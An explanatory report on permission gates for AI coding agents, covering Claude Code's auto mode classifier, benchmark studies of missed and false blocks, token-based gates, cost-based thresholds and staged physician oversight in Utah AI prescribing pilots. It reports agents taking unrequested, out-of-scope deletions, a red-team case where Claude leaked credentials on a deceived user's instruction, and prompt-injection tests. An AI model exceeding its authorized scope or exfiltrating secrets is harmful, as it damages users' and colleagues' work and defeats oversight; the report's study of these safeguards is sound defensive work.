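Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people stop reading prompts they see all day, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Many users had turned prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them.

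A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is out of bounds, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic's comparison with plans, the outlines that the agent submits before starting work, is slightly better evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, so they do object when they read something closely, but plans also give them more to disagree with.

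To measure attention directly, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

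Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that required approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but just 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed. They also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

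The study has several limits:

- The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.
- They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. That could have made them more careful or more willing to click through.
- The commands were clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the task. That favors a classifier that compares each action with the user's request.
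- The comparison covers only misses. It does not show how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have stopped.
- Anthropic designed the study and sells the product.

Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The result also provides little evidence about developers who read every command. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backward for such users, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

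Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who prefers manual approval and what they work on.

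A third test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The gate had almost nothing left to stop, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the gate. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims on this point.

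### Vague requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave some doubt about what the user wants. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests name a single target, while in others the user says only that "the stale jobs" could use attention. An answer key for each request lists the items the agent may change.

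The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones.

| | Unauthorized actions | Misses | Authorized actions | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits in the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
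| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier does not review. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can use version control to inspect and undo them. But in the benchmark, some of those files were live records of jobs, services and stored objects, so changing a record had the same effect as running a command. Blocking-only and required-to-pass conditions have no effect on these edits because the gate never checks them.

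The classifier also did badly on the actions it did review. It blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones. Only 55% of its blocks were correct, which is about what random blocking would have achieved, since 57% of the actions it reviewed were unauthorized.

The gate was stricter when a request involved production systems or other shared resources. Across all actions, its miss rate was 75% for these requests and 88% for low-impact ones, but its false block rate was also higher, at 35% compared with 9%. This looks more like a lower threshold for judging an action dangerous than a better ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

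Ji and colleagues also ran the tasks with no permission gate. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely without the gate and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. They ran each task once per setting, so chance could account for the gap.

The 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, whereas Anthropic drew its cases from ordinary work. The benchmark also used simulated systems, a single model, and action labels from a language model. A person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 44.

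### Stating what the user allows

A checker can miss an out-of-scope action on AmPermBench because it ignored a limit or because nobody told it about the limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They reported in November 2026 that, on the same 128 tasks, the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, and wrongly blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorized ones.

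The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not say so, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but Yang and colleagues' count suggests that many of the limits it applied were not in the requests.

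The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and project (or, for branches, which protected names) the permission covered. They ran each checker on the recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
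| Claude Code | 16 of 24 (67%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 77 of 84 (92%) | 17 and 22 of 84 (20% and 26%) in two runs | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 29% | 2% |

According to the paper's summary, these miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26% on the 132 actions with a missing rule, but the counts in its results cover all 143 actions. Either way, both errors fell together because the added sentence gave the checkers evidence they had lacked.

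Adding other kinds of information did not help on its own. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common procedure, and the overall miss rate was 58% with the usual evidence and 59% when they added the results of earlier commands and facts such as who owned each item. Knowing that a branch belongs to a colleague does not rule out deleting it unless the user has limited the task to their own branches. When the request stated the scope, adding the same information reduced the miss rate from 9% to 1%.

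Results from earlier commands mattered most for checking job cancellations, because a cancel command may contain only a job number. Checkers given the scope but not these results missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, and adding the results reduced that to 4%. Claude Code's classifier does not normally receive command results, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. It therefore cannot verify some limits, even when the user has stated them.

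The remaining misses in Codex had a different cause. Its checker rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. If the checker had required more than a low authorization rating for an action to pass, the misses in that run would have fallen from 22 to 6. The study does not report how many authorized actions also received a low rating, so it is unclear how many of them this requirement would have blocked.

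Stating the scope also changed what the agents proposed. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. With only 128 runs per product, the true rate of out-of-scope tasks could still be as high as about 2.3%, but under the original requests, 13 to 54 of the tasks had ended with out-of-scope changes, depending on the product.

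These results show what happens when the stated scope is complete and correct, because the researchers wrote it from the answer key. They did not test partial or mistaken scope statements, or measure how often users would write one. The checkers are also inconsistent. Given the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three separate runs.

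Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction like "don't push" as a reason to block until the user withdraws it. But Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. For a firm guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule in the settings, which applies before the classifier runs.

### When a refusal counts as a block

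Yang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model would make a better checker by sending Claude Code's recorded requests to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the default, Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 missed 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 10 for Sonnet 5.

The stronger model refused all 197 requests for the slower review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so every action the fast filter flagged stayed blocked. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions from tasks with planted attacks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

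Because the slower review never returned a verdict, a blocking-only rule would have let every flagged action go ahead.

| | Default checker | Stronger checker, refusal blocks | Stronger checker, refusal allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, out of 24 | 10 | 1 | 24 |
| False blocks, out of 224 | 23 | 134 | 0 |

Neither rule makes a checker useful if it doesn't return an answer. Under the required-to-pass rule, the fast filter alone decides what gets blocked, and under the blocking-only rule, nothing gets blocked. A team would have adopted the stronger model if it measured only misses, or preferred the gate that stopped nothing if it measured only false blocks.

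Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice wrongful refusals quickly, but denials caused by a missing verdict could be harder to spot than ordinary blocks. According to Anthropic, when a safety system refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code denies the action but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials or count it toward the limits of three and 20. The agent still receives a message about the problem, and the text beneath the command shows whether the verdict was missing or the action was judged unsafe. A team that counted these two kinds of denial separately would have found the fault at once.

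### Requiring a token before a risky call

A gate can check permission without asking a model to infer it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested a gate that allows a high-risk call only if the system has already issued a valid token for it. The token is a signed digital permit that specifies what kind of action is allowed, where the permit applies and when it expires. A program outside the model verifies the token, and the model never receives it, so nothing the model writes can authorize a call.

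Requiring a token from the user is a required-to-pass condition, and checking for one requires no judgment about danger. For example, a user might issue a token that allows deleting only their own local branches. A command to delete a remote branch would then fail for lack of a token, however reasonable it looked. Under auto mode, the same command would proceed if the classifier did not flag it as dangerous or wrongly classified a vague request as consent.

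Leong ran three models in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with a gate on file deletion. In one set of trials, a message from an approved source asked for a deletion, but the system had issued no token. The models attempted 123 restricted calls, and the gate denied them all. In other trials a token existed, but the models tried 83 times to delete something outside its scope, and the gate denied those attempts too.

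These zeros show that Leong built the program correctly, since it denies any call without a valid token by design. They do not show that a determined attacker could never defeat it, so they are not comparable to a classifier's miss rate. The result also depends on how the program reads a command. Leong compared two ways of checking a file's location, and the simpler one would have allowed 34 of the 83 attempts because it did not work out where the path led. Those would have been false passes, like the one from the blocklist that failed to recognize a branch's full name.

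The gate let most legitimate work through. When the owner had approved a deletion and the system had issued a token, the models carried out at least one approved deletion in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures occurred because a limit on the length of the models' replies cut off some calls. With a higher limit, the models carried out at least one approved deletion in 144 of 150 trials. In normal use, the gate would also wrongly block any acceptable call for which nobody had remembered to issue a token.

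A token also does not establish that the user wants a particular action. In 42 trials, a message from an approved source contained instructions to delete files. A valid token covered the deletion, but the owner had not requested it. The files were deleted in 31 of those trials, and the gate had applied its rule correctly. Narrower tokens would reduce the possible damage, but people would have to issue them more often, and those who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

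The classifier's authorization test has a similar weakness when the user has been deceived. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The request had come from the user, so a check on the user's intent had nothing unusual to find. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the upload regardless of who asked.

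## Choosing a condition for a given action

The right condition for an action depends on how likely the action is to be harmful and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let L be the loss when a harmful action goes ahead, B the loss when the gate stops an acceptable one, and π (pi) the chance that the action is harmful, given everything the gate knows. On average, letting the action proceed loses πL and stopping it loses (1 − π)B. The gate should therefore let the action proceed when:

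πL < (1 − π)B

π < B / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of harm. If the two losses are equal, it is 50%. If L is 100 times B, it is 1/101, or about 1%, so the gate should stop even an action that is 98% likely to be acceptable.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. If it refuses a payment, it loses $20 by annoying an honest customer or gains $20 by stopping a thief. For a $100 payment, L is $120 and B is $22, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above about 15%. For a $10,000 payment, that threshold falls to about 2%.

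### Scores and missing answers

The same number determines both the threshold for a score and the default for a missing answer. A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that 10% of actions scoring 0.10 are harmful. The gate can use a calibrated score as π and set the threshold at B/(L + B). Some scores rank actions correctly but are too extreme to use as probabilities. For those, Elkan recommends finding the threshold from data.

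A calibrated score can also go out of date. Suppose a team calibrates its score when 5% of proposed actions are unacceptable, and that rate then falls to 0.5%. If nothing else about the actions has changed, Elkan's formula gives an action that scores 10% only about a 1% chance of being unacceptable.

When the check gives no answer, π keeps the value it had before the check ran, which is the base rate if answers go missing at random. The table gives π for the branch check from the first section, which misses 20% of unacceptable deletions and wrongly fails 2% of acceptable ones.

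| Check returns | π at a base rate of 5% | π at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| No answer | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fail | 68% | 17% |

The gate should stop the action in every row where π is above the break-even chance. That gives the best design for each ratio of L to B:

| Best design | L/B at a base rate of 5% | L/B at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | Under 0.5 | Under 5 |
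| Blocking-only | 0.5 to 19 | 5 to 199 |
| Required-to-pass | 19 to 93 | 199 to 975 |
| Stop everything, or find a better check | Over 93 | Over 975 |

If L is 100 times B and the base rate is 5%, neither condition is good enough, because even a deletion that passes is slightly too risky. If the agent improves and the base rate falls to 0.5%, blocking-only becomes the best choice, even though the check, L and B are unchanged.

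### When someone can silence the check

Answers do not always go missing at random. For example, a check may time out more often on long, unusual commands. If those commands are also more dangerous, π is higher than the base rate.

An adversary who can stop the check from answering makes this much worse. Suppose the base rate is 0.5% and the check gives no answer on 2% of acceptable actions. If every harmful action came from someone who could prevent an answer, the chance of harm when an answer is missing would be 20%. If only a tenth of harmful actions came from such people, and the check gave no answer on 2% of the other harmful actions, the chance would still be about 3%. With L at 100 times B, both figures are above the break-even chance of 1%, so a blocking-only condition would be wrong under these attacks even though it was right when answers went missing only by accident.

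A required-to-pass condition prevents harmful actions from getting through in this way. But it also lets anyone who can keep the check from returning a result stop all the work, with a loss of B for each acceptable action. A designer who expects such attacks therefore has to protect the check, whichever condition the gate uses.

### The argument for required-to-pass

The usual argument for a required-to-pass condition has three premises:

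1. A harmful action would do large or irreversible damage.
2. Waiting is safe.
3. A pass is good evidence that the action is acceptable.

Large damage raises L, but it favors a required-to-pass condition only if harm is also likely enough. At a base rate of 0.5%, a loss 100 times as bad as a false block still favors blocking-only. For rare disasters, expected loss can be a poor guide because nobody knows L or π well. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets an agent proceed only if its expected loss is no more than the loss from abstaining and the chance of a loss above a set size is small.

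Irreversible damage is not always large. For example, deleting a temporary file usually does little harm. Irreversibility matters more when it limits what the agent can do next. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the damage from an early irreversible mistake includes everything that follows from it. If an agent deletes the old copy of a database before finding out that the new copy is incomplete, L includes the failure of the whole migration.

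Waiting is safe if the system has a safe state, one in which it can remain without harm while the gate holds the action. For example, leaving an undeleted branch on the server overnight harms nobody. When Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing by default, they also assumed that a wrongful refusal is safe.

Medicine has many cases where waiting is harmful. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting toxic chemotherapy. If the action is giving the treatment and the check is a test for the disease, malaria treatment needs a blocking-only condition, so that it starts unless the test rules the disease out, while chemotherapy needs a required-to-pass condition.

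Sometimes neither acting nor holding back is safe, so "when in doubt, don't act" doesn't help. Anticoagulant drugs prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, so a patient who has already had one clot faces a risk with or without them. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) recommends treatment if the risk of another clot is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots the drug prevents. If the drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, the threshold would be 2.5%. For a patient who considered a bleed twice as bad as a clot, it would be 5%.

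A system can also lose its safe state partway through a task. Suppose an agent takes a shop's website offline to move its database, and the gate then cannot verify the command that brings the site back. The shop loses sales every minute it waits. The designer would do better to put a required-to-pass condition on taking the site offline, while waiting is still harmless, and a blocking-only condition on restoring it.

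The premise about evidence fails when the check is weak, for example because of approval fatigue. Suppose a reviewer stops only 13.6% of unacceptable actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and never stops an acceptable one. At a base rate of 5%, approval lowers π only to 4.3%. Requiring approval is then the best design only if L is between 19 and 22 times B. If L is lower, the gate shouldn't wait for the reviewer, and if it is higher, approval isn't enough to let the action through.

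### The argument for blocking-only

Blocking-only conditions have their own set of premises:

1. Harmful actions are rare.
2. People can detect the harm and reverse it.
3. False blocks are costly, or lead people to switch the gate off.

How rare harm has to be depends on the ratio of L to B. A base rate of 0.5% is low enough if L is 50 times B, but not if L is 500 times B. The team also needs enough trials to support its estimate of the rate.

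Whether people can reverse the harm is often less clear than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third requirement even if the sender can delete it.

They also tested some common ways of undoing an action:

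- Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased any changes a colleague had made since.
- Undoing a commit in Git during an unfinished merge brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.
- Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor.

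These tests show that an action with an undo command is not necessarily reversible. The tests were small, and the researchers chose them to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often undoing fails in general.

Somebody also has to notice the harm in time. Suppose restoring a deleted branch takes 10 minutes if someone notices the deletion before the server's clean-up, and otherwise the team loses two working days (960 minutes). Suppose also that a false block wastes 5 minutes.

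| Deletions noticed in time | L (average loss) | Break-even chance | Best condition at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5 minutes | 8% | Blocking-only |
| 70% | 295 minutes | 1.7% | Required-to-pass |

Even when the team notices 95% of bad deletions in time, most of the average loss comes from the other 5%. So a daily email listing deleted branches might help as much as a stricter gate.

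The risk that people will switch the gate off can outweigh the other considerations. Suppose the branch check also gives no answer on 2% of deletions, and consider 1,000 proposals at a base rate of 5%. The required-to-pass gate stops about 38 acceptable deletions and misses 9.8 unacceptable ones, while the blocking-only gate stops about 19 and misses 10.8. A user who switches the gate off lets all 50 unacceptable deletions through. If the extra false blocks lead more than 2.5% of users to do that, the required-to-pass gate lets more unacceptable deletions through overall than the blocking-only gate.

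This is a good reason to avoid needless false blocks, but not necessarily to use a blocking-only condition. The team could make the check return a result more reliably, which would remove the extra false blocks, or an administrator could prevent users from switching the gate off. But if the gate stays on and holds up urgent work, each false block still causes a loss of B.

### Who bears each cost

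The rule adds up losses as if they all fell on one person, but they often fall on different people. In Elkan's example, the bank pays for fraud, and the honest customer is embarrassed when a card is refused. The bank counts that embarrassment only as far as it affects its business, so it may refuse too many payments.

With coding agents, the bias can go the other way. The user loses 5 minutes to a false block, while a colleague may lose two days of work to a bad deletion. The break-even chance is about 0.5% if the user counts the colleague's whole loss, but about 5% if the user counts only a tenth of it. At a base rate of 2%, the user would then choose a blocking-only condition, even though the team would be better off with a required-to-pass one. This is a reason to have someone who answers for both losses, such as the project's owner, choose the condition.

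Liability can move some of the loss back to the party that controls the gate. For example, a company that must compensate the people its product harms has a financial reason to count their losses when it sets B and L.

### Different conditions for different actions

A gate can use required-to-pass conditions for irreversible actions and blocking-only conditions for reversible ones. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows this reasoning by exempting file edits that a developer can undo. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible.

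Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

| Class | Can the effects be undone? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There are none | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Never act without authorization |

By default, their program asks a person about any action in R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the agent's existing permission settings. It treats an action it does not recognize as R4, so classification is a required-to-pass condition for leaving an action to those settings.

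A team can move an action into a lower class by making a backup first. The program treats a file edit as restorable only if the system has confirmed the backup, and in the experiments, the edit did not go ahead when the backup failed. A required-to-pass condition on the backup, which is easy and reliable, makes it reasonable to be lenient about the edit, which is harder to judge. *Parallax* (2026) proposes similar snapshots but acknowledges that they cannot reverse effects outside the system, for which it recommends human approval.

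Waghmare and Sufi measured the trade-off by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counting the points where different gates would have required approval. They could link 29 successful attacks to specific actions.

| Gate asks about | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Successful harmless runs with no prompt, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 312 |
| Everything except reading | 18 | 118 |
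| R2 to R4, with session tracking | 29 | 119 |

With session tracking, once an agent has read any data, the gate treats actions that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught 11 additional attacks, all because it counted a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The narrow gate interrupted far fewer harmless runs but missed two-thirds of the attacks. The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, and a replay cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

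Sorting actions into classes also produces errors. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the program's ratings with help from an AI model, he agreed with only 75 and raised 67 to a higher class. Many of the disagreements were about what counts as an effect, such as whether to include the notification that a change sends out.

Sorting actions by the cost of undoing them may work better than giving each a yes-or-no label. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget if undoing its outcomes costs no more than that budget, and suggests that an agent ask a person when no acceptable budget is enough. This fits the cost rule because L includes the cost of undoing an action. Designers can also lower L directly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests adding ways to compensate for an action's effects and leaving irreversible steps until late in a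 task, when the user has had more time to change course.

AWS recommends setting a time limit on approval requests and, if nobody answers in time, sending the request to a second reviewer or applying a safe default. For an irreversible action, the safe default is normally not to act, unless waiting would be more harmful.

### Loosening the gate as evidence builds up

A gate can also start strict and loosen as the system proves reliable, much as a canary release reaches more users after each successful stage. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions without an office visit. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that physicians would oversee the system in three stages.

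| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Required-to-pass |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription afterward | Later review |
| 3 | The rest | Review a sample afterward | Sampled later review |

Accounts differ on the timing of the reviews. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews, then weekly samples.

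After the first stage, the physicians are no longer part of a gate, because the prescription goes out before they see it. Their reviews can still catch a mistake early enough to limit the harm. The only controls that still apply before a prescription goes out are limits on what the system may do. It can treat only adults, cannot handle severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. These limits keep L small, which makes later review easier to justify than it would be for chemotherapy.

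The company must also meet a required-to-pass condition to move to the next stage. According to ABC News, it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the agreement target were applied to 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of meeting it. A system with a true rate of 96%, close to the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, would have about a 21% chance of failing.

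The target of no serious adverse events is weaker evidence. If none occurred in 100 patients, that would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Physicians also approve every prescription in the first stage, so the result measures the AI and the physicians together, but the physicians are less involved afterward. The case for loosening after 100 patients must rest mainly on the agreement rate and on what doctors already know about the drugs. Nolla calls acne treatment low-risk and "backed by decades of clinical evidence."

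Utah has also tried to hold the company responsible for mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm that the system's output causes.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately makes sense because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence of how the system will do with antidepressants. Cases that are complex or involve conflicting information go to a physician in every phase, so they still have a required-to-pass condition after routine cases no longer do.

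The dispute over that pilot was partly about the harm caused by waiting. Doctronic argued that people who cannot get timely refills go without their medicine (Medical Economics, 2026). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the program because of the danger of renewing prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a physician was still reviewing every refill before it reached the pharmacy. That answers the objection only during the first phase, and by July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).
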